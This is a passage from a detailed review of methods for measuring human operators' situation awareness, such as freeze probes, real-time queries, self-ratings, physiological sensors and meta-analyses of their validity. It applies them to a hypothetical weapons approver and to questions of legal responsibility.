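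The percentage of correct answers can mislead here, because some people accept doubtful statements readily and others reject them. McGuinness separates this tendency from knowledge with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint target on a screen. It uses two figures. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that the operator accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements that they accept. The operator's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

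d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose an approver accepts 80% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones. On a bell curve, 80% of the area lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above the middle, and 30% lies below a point 0.524 below it. So

d′ = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37

Someone who accepted true and false statements equally often would have a d′ of zero, however many they accepted. The measure of the approver's leaning is minus half the sum of the two z values. Here it is −0.16, a slight tendency to accept.

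McGuinness used the method in February 2003, in an American-led military experiment in which teams from five countries worked together online to understand an invented crisis. Every two hours, the 58 participants judged whether five statements were true. Over two weeks, 45 of them judged at least 100 statements each. One national team accepted 81% of the true statements, while the other four averaged 68%, but it also accepted 45% of the false ones, the highest rate of any team. All five teams were about equally able to tell true statements from false ones, with a sensitivity (d′) between 1.1 and 1.3, so the first team accepted more true statements because it was readier to say "true", rather than because it was better informed.

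An approver with that habit might also accept a machine's recommendations too readily. McGuinness lists this as an open question because nobody had shown that people who lean towards "true" on a questionnaire do the same when they assess a real situation.

He also warns that true/false statements need a factual answer and so cannot test awareness of intentions or future possibilities. This is less of a problem for movements in a scripted simulation, because track 2207's position a minute later is already set. It remains a problem for many of the projections an approver has to make, such as what a pilot would do after a third warning. The method is therefore weakest at level 3, where the approver in the invented session did worst.

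### Not knowing that you don't know

Suppose two approvers both mark "Track 2207 is descending" as true. The first has heard a crew member shout that the aircraft is diving and rates their confidence as very high. The second has lost track of the altitude, guesses, and rates their confidence as very low. Both would get the same SAGAT score. But the first approver is more dangerous, because they see no reason to check the readout before pressing the button, while the second knows they are unsure and could check it.

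Confidence ratings could also help a criminal court tell near-certainty from suspicion, a difference that ordinary SA queries do not record. If the suspicious approver in the earlier example had marked "Track 2207 is a civil aircraft" as true with moderate confidence, the answer would be direct evidence of suspicion. An approver who confidently marked it false would have better grounds for claiming an honest mistake, although someone might still ask why they had not checked.

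Researchers call people well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy. The simplest measure is average confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. An approver who is 90% confident on average and right 75% of the time scores +0.15, which indicates overconfidence.

Average confidence can still hide whether operators know which of their beliefs are unreliable. Suppose two approvers each judge 20 statements and get 15 right. One gives a confidence of 75% every time. The other averages 83% on the correct answers and 50% on the wrong ones, or about 75% overall. Both have a calibration score of roughly zero, but only the second is more confident when right than when wrong. McGuinness planned to measure this difference by applying signal detection theory a second time, treating each confidence rating as a judgement about whether the answer was correct.

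His results from the five-nation experiment depend heavily on how words are converted into numbers. In the paper, every team came out underconfident, and the team most inclined to say "true" was by far the worst calibrated, at −0.26. The accompanying slides use ratings from the same experiment but put them on a scale from 0.5 to 1. On that scale, every team came out overconfident, and the same team was the best calibrated, at +0.07.

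The scale in the slides makes more sense, because McGuinness had told participants to mark a guess as "very low", and a guess between true and false is right half the time. If "very low" converts to a number well below 0.5, a person who guesses and admits it will look underconfident. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a percentage between 50 and 100, as Lee and colleagues did in a 1997 study of car drivers that McGuinness describes. The older drivers in that study were slightly less accurate than the younger ones and distinctly overconfident. Nobody in an inquiry should call an approver overconfident based on a five-word scale that a researcher later converted to numbers.

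### Do blank screens only test memory?

One long-standing objection to freezing a simulation is that it tests what operators remember, which may differ from what they were aware of. The objection has two versions, and Endsley's evidence addresses only one of them.

One concern is that operators forget things while they are answering questions during a freeze. Endsley tested this by checking whether answers became less accurate the longer a freeze lasted. She found no sign that pilots' memories had decayed after five or six minutes, which is longer than most freezes. She argues that this is to be expected because people best remember information they have attended to and worked with.

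The second version is harder to answer. An operator may never memorise a number because it is always on the screen. Air traffic controllers talk about "having the picture", and *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, 2003) adopts a definition of SA in which that picture directs where a person looks next. On this view, someone who knows where to find the altitude, and when they will need it, has good awareness. Blanking the screen removes the display they rely on. Endsley's delay test cannot settle this, because information that an operator never memorised cannot fade. Some researchers prefer to leave the displays on and time the answers, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM).

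The objection is strong when operators are asked for the exact altitude of one aircraft among thirty. It is much weaker when approvers are asked whether the aircraft they are about to destroy is climbing or descending, because they should have taken that in by the time they consent.

What a wrong answer shows also depends on whether the operator left a blank or gave a false answer. An operator who left a blank may only have been relying on the screen for the number. A definite false answer is harder to explain that way. If the battle on the Vincennes could have been frozen just before the captain's decision, he would presumably have said that the aircraft was descending, because his crew had told him so. His error would have been a mistaken belief, not a lapse of memory. SAGAT scores blanks and false answers alike, which does little harm when comparing two displays, but an investigator judging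 one person would need to distinguish them.

Operators can also answer correctly without having looked. Endsley encourages guessing because operators also use expectations from experience in real decisions. But an approver who never looked at track 2207's altitude might correctly answer "climbing" because aircraft leaving that airfield usually are. The approver would have given the same answer just as confidently if the aircraft had been an attacker diving, so a confidence rating would not reveal the problem. The experimenter would need some scenarios in which the usual expectation is wrong.

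### Does the interruption change what people do?

The other long-standing objection is that a freeze interferes with the task. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* quotes two critics, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who thought that stopping a simulation to question a pilot was "likely to disturb the very phenomena the investigator wishes to observe". Operators might lose their train of thought, prepare for the queries instead of doing the job, or learn from the queries what they should watch.

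Endsley tested whether freezes affect performance by varying their number and length. She found no ill effects from as many as three freezes in a 15-minute trial, or from freezes of up to two minutes.

Endsley then tested whether the threat of a freeze changes behaviour. Six former fighter pilots each flew 15 trials of a simulated mission against four computer-controlled aircraft, 90 trials in all. In five of each pilot's trials, she said that she would measure only performance. In the other ten she said that a freeze might come, and in five of those it did, for two minutes. The pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down slightly more often when warned of a freeze that never came, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22). Afterwards they said that the warning had made no difference to them.

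These results make a large disruption unlikely, at least for fighter pilots, but they do not rule out a small one. A modest effect would be hard to detect with only thirty trials in each condition, especially since the analysis did not separate the effect of the freezes from differences in skill between the pilots. Kills and losses are also crude measures. A pilot who expects questions might watch fuel or distant aircraft more closely without winning or losing more fights, and his SAGAT score would then overstate how aware he normally is.

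Endsley relies mainly on selecting queries at random to avoid teaching operators what to watch. If the queries cover everything the job requires, no single topic stands out. She warns that when researchers ask only about the topic they are studying, operators shift their attention to it, and an apparent improvement may come from paying less attention to something else.

This protection is weaker for an approver who makes only one decision. If the simulation stops 30 seconds into the ninety and a query asks whether the track is inside a civil air corridor, the approver may check the corridor as soon as the displays return, and refuse an attack they would otherwise have approved. The experimenter could end the run at the freeze and still measure what the approver knew, but then the approver would never make the decision. If the queries come after the decision instead, people who have just approved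 an attack may remember the evidence for it better than the evidence against it. Endsley suggests running half the trials without freezes as a check on performance. With approvers, comparing the two halves would show whether the queries had changed how often they refused.

Even a harmless freeze requires a simulation that can be stopped. Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag, who studied American F-15 pilots, rejected SAGAT because they wanted measures that would also work during training in real aircraft (their paper is in Garland and Endsley). Salmon and colleagues see a similar difficulty in command and control, which researchers may have to study during exercises in the field. A freeze would then require everyone to stop at the same moment, including the crews of any real ships and aircraft taking part.

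## How can awareness be measured while the task keeps running?

Freezing the task is hard in a live exercise and impossible in a battle, so some researchers question operators while they work. Others try to infer awareness from operators' eye, brain and heart activity. Green and colleagues point out that military testers have no standard method. The methods also do not all measure the same thing.

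### Asking with the displays on

The best-known real-time method is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried it on 12 air traffic control instructors, who guided simulated aircraft at a training centre in Oklahoma City. Each query began with a call on the telephone line that controllers use in their normal work, and the researchers had warned the instructors that some calls would be questions. Once the instructor picked up, an experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two flights was lower, then timed how long the instructor took to reply. The traffic kept moving and the radar display stayed on, so the instructor could look for the answer.

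This procedure measures how long people take to pick up the phone and how long they then take to answer the question. The instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer. Researchers treat the first time as a sign of workload, because busy people take longer to pick up, and the time to answer correctly as the measure of awareness. They also record how many answers are correct, but accuracy is less informative than in a freeze probe, because most people can read an answer off a screen.

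Durso and colleagues assume that awareness sometimes consists of knowing where to find a fact. A controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign, but should know where to find it when speaking to the pilot. In *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, Strybel, Vu and colleagues explain that operators who remember a fact can answer a question about it at once. Those who remember only where it is displayed need a moment longer, and those who remember neither have to search.

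SPAM questions often compare two aircraft instead of asking for one aircraft's exact altitude. *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, a description of the method for air traffic researchers, explains that this is because controllers don't memorise isolated numbers they can see on the screen. It adds that spoken questions are a poor way to test a person's picture of where everything is, which is easier to draw on a map.

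Some real-time probes leave out the acceptance step. Someone with a natural reason to ask, such as a pilot's co-pilot, asks the question during the work. In an air-defence simulation, someone playing a senior officer might call and ask, "What is 2207 doing?" The question sounds like part of the job, but a slow reply could mean that the approver did not know or was busy with something else. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has adapted an existing measure into its own query technique for studying how controllers work with automation.

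### One question, two results

Suppose an approver has heard a crew member shout that track 2207 is diving and has not looked at its altitude since. The table shows what could happen if an experimenter asked the same question using each method 30 seconds after the software recommended an attack.

| | Freeze probe | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | The simulation stops and the displays go blank | A tone sounds, and the approver accepts the question 6 seconds later |
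| Question | Is track 2207 climbing or descending? | Is track 2207 climbing or descending? |
| What the approver does | Remembers the shout | Looks at the altitude readout |
| Answer | Descending | Climbing |
| Result | Wrong | Correct, in 3.4 seconds |

The freeze probe reveals the approver's false belief about the altitude. SPAM shows that the approver can find the altitude quickly, but looking it up to answer the question also corrects the belief, so the approver may now refuse an attack they were about to approve.

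SPAM can also make a careful person look less aware. For someone about to fire a missile, checking the readout is a better habit than trusting memory, but an approver who already knows that the track is climbing and still checks will take longer to answer.

There is also no general standard for a good response time. Strybel and colleagues note that scores on questions written for a particular scenario can be compared only within one experiment. An approver's deadline would at least provide a practical limit, since an answer is no use if it takes longer to find than the time remaining.

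### Knowing a fact and knowing where to find it

Whether an approver must hold a fact in mind depends on the charge. A fast SPAM answer shows only that the approver could have known it, which is not enough for a crime that requires actual knowledge under Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

If ordinary approvers can find the altitude in three or four seconds under realistic pressure, their response times are evidence that checking was feasible. That evidence could count against an approver under the duty to verify a target or the reasonable-commander test.

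An approver who can find one fact in time may not be able to find them all. The earlier list for track 2207 had seven entries, and looking them all up at four seconds each would take 28 of the 90 seconds. Four seconds is optimistic for some of them, because no display shows whether the aircraft's behaviour is hostile. An approver who is also watching small boats may have much less than 90 seconds.

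An approver can reasonably leave some details on the screen until they are needed, but a fact they never look up cannot affect the decision. The question in a SPAM trial prompts them to look, but there may be no such prompt in a real engagement, and an approver who is sure the aircraft is diving has little reason to check.

### What the questions cost

Answering questions takes time and attention away from the task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), which brings together 14 systematic reviews of SA measures, reports that 6 of 15 studies using SPAM, which questions people during the task, found that it harmed performance or raised workload. None of 11 studies found either effect from SAGAT, which pauses the task to ask questions. Pausing the task may therefore disturb people less than questioning them while they work.

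Strybel and colleagues compared the two methods. Thirteen licensed pilots flew simulated approaches to Dallas–Fort Worth airport while keeping a set distance behind another aircraft. Their airspeed varied more on flights with SPAM questions than on flights with freezes, which suggests that SPAM interfered with their flying. Their own ratings of workload did not differ significantly between the two methods. But the pilots received a SPAM question every two minutes, compared with only two freezes per flight, so the schedule may explain some of the extra variation. They also flew no test flights without questions, so the experiment cannot show how steadily they would have flown without them.

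If an approver with 90 seconds took 10 seconds to accept a question, 3 to listen to it and 4 to answer, that single query would use almost a fifth of the time available.

Letting people postpone questions protects the task but biases the results. Moens and colleagues relay the criticism that operators can wait until their workload drops before answering. Suppose an approver receives ten questions while the radar picture is quiet and ten while deciding whether to fire. They answer all ten in the quiet period, nine correctly, but only four while deciding, two correctly. Their overall accuracy is 79% (11 of 14), but their accuracy while deciding is only 50%, based on four answers. Researchers should report which questions operators ignored, and when, instead of dropping them from the score.

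The time a person takes to accept a question is an imperfect measure of workload. In the experiment by Strybel and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.32 with the pilots' own workload ratings, so the two shared only about a tenth of their variation. Workload can also affect the time between accepting a question and answering it, because the person may have to deal with something else first.

Questions can also change what people pay attention to. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 psychology students who had never controlled air traffic. In a 16-minute simulation, the researchers called most of them every two minutes and asked three yes-or-no questions. Some students got only perception questions, some got only comprehension or projection questions, and some got a mixture. A control group got no calls.

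The control group let the fewest aircraft come too close to one another, and the students who answered projection questions let the most. Answering questions about the future apparently distracted these beginners more than it helped them anticipate. In a second simulation, everyone received the mixed questions. The projection group still took longer to answer than some of the other groups, but the groups no longer differed significantly in how well they kept aircraft apart. The researchers concluded that the questions interfered briefly and had little lasting effect. They also cite an earlier experiment by Bacon and Strybel, which found that questions about coming events had no consistent effect on how people handled them.

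These results are only partly reassuring for anyone testing approvers, because the students had 16 minutes to recover from a distraction and the approver has only 90 seconds. Like a freeze, a question that does no lasting harm could still change the one decision the experimenter wanted to observe.

### Reading eyes, brains and hearts

Sensors could avoid these problems if they revealed what operators know without the need for questions. An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Other sensors record heartbeat, breathing or sweat. None of them detects awareness directly, so researchers look for patterns in the data that correlate with scores on SA questions.

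*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 articles that compared physiological signals with direct measures of situation awareness. The direct measures correlated with the aspects of eye movement that people consciously control. The evidence on heart activity was mixed. The EEG results were consistently positive, but came from too few studies for a firm conclusion.

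Even the evidence on eye movements is uneven. Moens and colleagues describe ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. That standard is easy to meet, because a researcher who tests many measures will sometimes find a correlation by chance.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to go further and predict people's scores. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley, who devised SAGAT.) Their 31 participants, aged 20 to 38, spent 24 minutes on a simulated flying task. They watched warning lights and dials, took over when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies and kept fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, six kinds of wearable sensor recorded their eye movements, brain activity, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, heartbeat,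 breathing and changes in the skin from sweating.

The researchers froze the simulation 12 times, every one and a half to two and a half minutes. At each freeze they asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. They adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and averaged them over three successive freezes to reduce the effect of luck. Then they built statistical models to predict these scores from the sensor readings, and tested the models on readings they had held back.

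They report accuracy as Q², the share of the variation in the held-back scores that a model accounts for. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a Q² of 0 means the model's predictions are no better than guessing the average every time.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| A separate model for each sensor, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
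| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Models built on randomly shuffled scores did worse than guessing the average, so the sensors seem to pick up something related to awareness. But the predictions are rough. The best result in the table, a Q² of 0.48, means the typical error is about 72% of what guessing the average would give. Smith and colleagues accept that the models may not yet be useful for intervening while someone is working. The single model predicted comprehension less accurately than the other levels of awareness.

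A predicted total also does not show which facts the person knows. An approver might have a high total and still wrongly believe that track 2207 is diving. An investigator would need to know about that belief to judge responsibility.

### A new person doing a new job

A model for use on a warship would have to work for people and a job that were not in its training data. Smith and colleagues divided their data into five parts and predicted each from the other four, but every part contained readings from every participant, so they did not test the model on new people or a new job. The model could therefore have succeeded partly by identifying people who usually scored well. The comparison with shuffled scores does not rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between a person and their usual score. Each score was also an average over three freezes, so a held-back score could share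 two of them with a score used to train the model.

The researchers used predictions for left-out participants as a check while choosing their models, but the figures in the table do not come from that check. The researchers suggest that future models may need adjusting to each individual, and warn that the results may not apply to other kinds of work. Smith and colleagues published the journal version of the study in April 2026.

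Pan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*. They studied 36 controllers, mostly trainees, who ran a simulated airport through camera screens while wearing eye trackers and heart monitors. Their model accounted for about 78% of the variation in SPAM scores. But they describe an ordinary division of the data into ten parts and no separate test on new people or a new task, so the result may again depend on the model having been trained on data from the same people.

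Pan and colleagues also used an unusual score, which gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.3. Under their formula, the slowest possible correct answer earns 0.7 and the fastest possible wrong answer still earns 0.3. Speed should earn no credit when the answer is wrong, as when an approver instantly says that a climbing airliner is diving.

No published model of SA appears to have been shown to work for a new person doing a new task. The nearest result is for alertness, which is simpler than SA. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports a model built to detect the decline in alertness that sets in during long, dull tasks. It was right 64% of the time for people and a task it had not been trained on, significantly better than chance. But a fully alert approver can still be wrong about an aircraft, as the crew of the Vincennes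 were.

### What could run on a real watch?

The description of SPAM for air traffic researchers says it could be used during a real shift "with extreme care", if traffic is light enough to do so safely. On a warship, that might mean asking questions on a quiet watch. Nobody should ask them while an approver is deciding whether to fire, because a distraction could kill people and the approver would be right to ignore the question.

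Answers are also harder to score outside a simulator. A ship's computer can confirm what altitude the display showed, but it cannot confirm that the aircraft was an airliner, or where it would be in a minute, until later events reveal this. Live questions can therefore test perception much more easily than comprehension or projection.

Large exercises allow more time for questions. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on staff officers' screens at two set times each day, and the exercise resumed once they had answered. This schedule may suit headquarters work that unfolds over days, but it would miss almost every 90-second decision.

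EEG would be difficult to use at sea. The wet electrodes that Smith and colleagues used took a long time to fit and were easily disturbed by movement. Eye tracking is more practical, and researchers have already used it outside simulators. But it has to be calibrated for each person, and Moens and colleagues report that it is less reliable in changing light and uncomfortable for people who wear glasses. Smith and colleagues included only people who could read the screen without glasses, and Pan and colleagues included only people with normal eyesight, but a navy could not choose its approvers by eyesight.

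Eye tracking is better suited to answering a narrow question than to producing an overall SA score. For example, it can show whether an approver looked at the altitude readout between the recommendation and the decision, which could matter to investigators after an incident. If the approver never looked, any belief about the altitude came from somewhere else, such as a crew member's shout. But an approver who did look may still have misread or disbelieved the number. In Pan and colleagues' model, controllers who returned more often to key areas of the screen had lower predicted SA, perhaps because they were rechecking things they had not understood.

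## Do the scores measure understanding, and do they predict good decisions?

Researchers judge eye trackers and EEG by how well they predict answers to situation awareness queries, so the queries need checking too. Nobody can check them directly, because there is no independent record of what an operator understood. Researchers instead test whether a measure detects expected differences, such as between a clear display and a confusing one, whether it agrees with other measures, and whether people who score well do the job well. A measure can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

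### Detecting a difference between groups

Mica Endsley reviewed 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct, Objective Measures of SA* (2021). She counted a measure as sensitive in a study if it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. (This is unrelated to d′, which is also called sensitivity.) By this definition, SAGAT was sensitive in 94% of the studies that used it, SPAM in 64%, and real-time probes that operators answer without first accepting a call in 73%.

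The figure for SAGAT depends on the studies included. Moens and colleagues explain that it was 85.5% across 152 studies and 94% in the 64 that used the method as Endsley intended. In those 64, researchers froze the task while it was under way, tested enough people, and analysed the answers by query or by level of awareness. Other researchers asked questions only at the end, used just one or two freezes, or added all the answers into a single total.

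It is reasonable to exclude studies that used the method badly, and a single total score can hide a real difference. But analysing each query separately gives researchers more chances of a false positive. If a new display has no effect and researchers test eight unrelated queries at the usual 5% level, they will get at least one significant result about 34% of the time.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that Endsley's sensitivity scores treated one significant result as enough to show sensitivity. They did not recalculate the scores, so nobody knows how far the 94% figure would fall. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a figure that high, but the percentage doesn't show how big the differences were or how many queries failed to detect them.

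A court could also easily misread the 94% sensitivity as meaning that SAGAT is right about 94 approvers in every 100. The earlier comparison of two displays would count as a success for SAGAT, although 15 of the 40 approvers with the better display got the answer wrong.

Endsley's review also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. This bears on the complaint that blank screens test memory, since people with good memories do not seem to have a general advantage. Operators may still look up some numbers on the screen instead of memorising them.

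### Counting only the successes

Endsley's review also covered predictive validity, which is how strongly scores are related to task performance. Researchers usually express this as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Endsley gave a paper one point if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation between SA and performance, and half a point if the correlation was only nearly significant. A paper with ten correlations got the full point whether one or all ten were significant. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so, which gave an overall average of 0.46.

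Bakdash and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army's research laboratory, collected all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of the 46 papers. Of these, 124 had failed Endsley's test of significance. Including them lowered the average to 0.29. The researchers also estimated how the effects are spread, and put about 92% of them below Endsley's average.

This kind of filter is especially misleading when studies are small. The typical paper had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant by Endsley's standard and about 0.27 to count as a near miss, so a study of 24 people could never bring her average below 0.27.

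Giving a paper a point for a single significant result has a similar effect. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41% chance of being significant. The typical paper reported three correlations, and Bakdash and colleagues calculate that three tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one significant result. Most papers would therefore get full marks even if the true relationship were modest.

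Even 0.29 may be too high. In 14 of the papers, researchers evidently tested another 139 relationships but either left out the results or said only that they were not significant. In ten papers, researchers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, which makes chance results look more certain.

Endsley justified the filter by noting, correctly, that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". Knowing about the second airliner behind track 2207, for example, may not affect how quickly an approver works through a queue of tracks. But she used the results to decide what was relevant. If a correlation is treated as relevant only when it is significant, no result can count against the claim that awareness predicts performance. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing down, before the experiment, which query scores should predict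 which outcomes.

### What a correlation of 0.26 means

Bakdash and colleagues also published their own meta-analysis in 2021, based on a systematic search of the literature. It covers 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of SA. The average correlation between SA scores and performance was 0.26.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. The square of 0.26 is about 0.07, so differences in SA scores account for about 7% of the differences in performance. The other 93% is associated with other factors, including skill, luck and errors in measuring SA or performance.

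If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that, of two operators picked at random, the one with the higher SA score will also perform better about 58% of the time. With Endsley's correlation of 0.46, the figure is about 65%. Chance alone would give 50%.

Individual effects also vary widely around the average. Bakdash and colleagues put their plausible range at −0.15 to 0.60. At 0.60, SA accounts for 36% of the variation in performance, while at −0.15, people with better scores do slightly worse. The average doesn't show where in this range a 90-second decision about track 2207 would fall. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that training or equipment that improves SA may not noticeably improve performance, and that the main theories of SA may need revising.

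Unreliable tests could explain part of the weakness. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a review of tests for medical staff, reports an internal consistency of 0.64 for one version of SAGAT and 0.76 for another, though the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality. Internal consistency normally runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far people who do well on some queries also do well on the rest. If an SA test had a reliability of 0.64 and the measure of performance had one of 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to about 0.39 between awareness and performance themselves, or 15% of the variation, but an investigator would still have only the unreliable score.

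Endsley's main answer to weak correlations predates this dispute. In 2000 she argued that people can make wrong decisions with perfect SA and good decisions with poor SA, because many other things affect what they do. In a study of approvals, the suspicious approver, who read the data correctly and still approved the attack, would have a high SA score and a terrible result, which would weaken the correlation even though the score was accurate.

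This argument helps anyone who wants to use the scores as evidence of responsibility, since they need to know what an approver understood separately from how the decision turned out. A score that rose and fell exactly with performance would add no information beyond the outcome. But defenders of a measure who do not count weak correlations with performance against it cannot then cite strong ones as support. They have to show by other means that it measures understanding, for example by comparing it with other measures.

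### Twenty students and a map

In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared three measures on the same people and checked each against performance. They recruited 20 students at Brunel University. Each student played a military commander in front of a wall of screens that showed the campus as a battlefield. The task came from the first stage of the Combat Estimate, a British military planning method.

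Reports from simulated soldiers in the field appeared on the map at set times. Each student had to mark taller buildings, routes, sensitive areas and hostile areas, along with events such as a sniper, a barricade, a bomb and a fire. The researchers compared each finished map with an expert's version, which had 25 markers. On average, students got 85.4% of the markers right, and 18 of the 20 students scored at least 80%.

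During random freezes, the students answered SAGAT-style queries on a laptop. Some queries were about the location and number of things like fires and armoured vehicles. Others were about which places were most vulnerable, or which routes troops might take to a target.

After the task each student filled in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the best-known self-rating. It has ten items, which people rate from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation: how unstable, complex and variable it was. Four concern the supply of attention, including alertness and spare mental capacity. The other three concern understanding: how much information the person had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed. The score is

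SA = U − (D − S)

where U, D and S are the totals for understanding, demand and supply. The students averaged 13.5 for understanding, 13.9 for demand and 20.15 for supply, so the average score was 13.5 − (13.9 − 20.15) = 19.75. The possible scores run from −14 to 46.

Finally, the researchers interviewed the students using the Critical Decision Method, in which people go back through their decisions and answer questions about their goals, what they were looking for, what information they had, whether they doubted it and what else they could have done. The researchers picked out keywords from each student's answers, linked them into a network of ideas and compared it with an expert's network. An idea in both networks counted as a hit, and one only in the student's counted as a false alarm. They used these counts to calculate a d′ for each student.

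| Measure | Average result | Correlation with map accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT, all queries | 11.35 of 24 | 0.66 |
| SAGAT, level 1 | 7.00 correct | Not significant |
| SAGAT, level 2 | 3.95 correct | 0.69 |
| SAGAT, level 3 | 0.40 correct | Not significant |
| SART | 19.75 | Not significant |
| Critical Decision Method | A separate d′ for each student | Not significant |

The three measures did not correlate significantly with one another either. Salmon and colleagues conclude that the measures assessed different things and that SAGAT was the most accurate for this task.

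The task helps explain why the correlation of 0.66 is much higher than the average in either meta-analysis. The students had to draw the situation, and the SAGAT queries covered the same situation, so the experiment compared two tests of similar knowledge. The correlation is therefore evidence that the queries measured that knowledge. The experiment did not test whether the students would have made good decisions with it, because they never had to decide whether to attack.

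With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. A small sample also makes it hard to show that two measures are unrelated. A correlation had to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so if the true correlation between SART and map accuracy were 0.3, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four. The correlations between SART and SAGAT scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.38, which is consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

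The experiment also provided little evidence about projection. No student got more than one level 3 query right, so an average of 0.40 means that eight students got one and twelve got none. The scores varied so little that they had little chance of correlating with anything. This is a serious gap for an approver who has to predict where a missile might go if it misses.

The students scored 85% on the map, which they drew with the screens on and could correct as they went, but only 47% on the queries, which they answered with the screens off. Someone can evidently produce a good record of a situation without being able to answer most questions about it from memory. Even accurate log entries would therefore be weak evidence of what an approver had in mind.

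The Critical Decision Method did badly, but in a setting that may not suit it. Salmon and colleagues had used it in earlier studies of command and control, where experts endorsed the results. They suspect that the students were unused to such interviews or that the questions were wrong. They still see a use for it in real operations, where nobody can list in advance everything a person ought to know. The method is also awkward to score, because calculating d′ requires a count of the wrong ideas that a person correctly left out, and an interview has no fixed list of those.

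### Feeling aware

No item in SART mentions a building, an aircraft or anything else in the situation. Suppose both approvers of the attack on track 2207 fill it in afterwards, before learning what they hit. The misinformed approver found the situation clear, while the suspicious one found it confusing.

| | Understanding | Demand | Supply | SART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed approver | 18 | 11 | 20 | 27 |
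| Suspicious approver | 11 | 16 | 20 | 15 |

The approver who was wrong about the aircraft scores much higher. The formula also produces a higher score when the watch is easy. If a quiet radar picture lowers the demand rating by six points, the SA score rises by six, even if the approver knows no more than before.

Real studies, reviewed in Endsley's *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), show a similar divergence. According to Moens and colleagues, some of these studies found a moderate correlation between SART and scores on SA queries, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect workload and how confident people feel. One experiment with McGuinness's true/false method fits this explanation well, because SART scores rose with people's confidence in their answers but fell as the answers became more accurate.

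People also rate their awareness higher when the task has gone well. An approver who learns that the missile destroyed an airliner will probably remember the situation as less clear than it seemed at the time, while one who learns that it destroyed a fighter may remember it as clearer.

Some kinds of self-assessment are more accurate. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* (McAnally, Morris and Best, 2017), beginners tried to spot changes in images that included military tactical displays, and after each response they estimated the probability that they had been right. They missed some changes, but in the first experiment their estimates were reasonably well calibrated. Judging one answer just after giving it is a narrower task than rating a whole episode, so "How sure are you that track 2207 is descending?" is a better question for an approver than "How well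 did you understand the situation?"

Observer ratings are not clearly better than self-ratings. Moens and colleagues describe a study of 14 people in infantry roles in which expert observers' ratings correlated with SAGAT scores. But in health care, where researchers have studied such ratings most, observers tend to rate SA less consistently than they rate skills such as communication. An observer can see an approver look at the altitude readout but can't see what the approver concludes from it.

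Two measures that both ask factual questions should agree better, and some evidence suggests they do. Salmon and colleagues cite an experiment by Debra Jones and Endsley with teams in a North American air-defence simulator. SAGAT scores correlated significantly with answers to real-time probes, and neither correlated with SART. This modestly supports the idea that the two kinds of query measure something in common.

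### What the 2026 reviews add

In one of two broader reviews published in 2026, Moens and colleagues brought together 14 systematic reviews for the journal *Human Factors*, covering at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring SA. They recommend SAGAT as the best current practice because it has the most evidence behind it.

They also point out that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. They are only partly worried by this, since those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. That is reassuring about the original experiments, but it doesn't answer Bakdash and colleagues' objection to how Endsley counted the results. Only four of the 14 reviews reported checking the quality of the studies they included.

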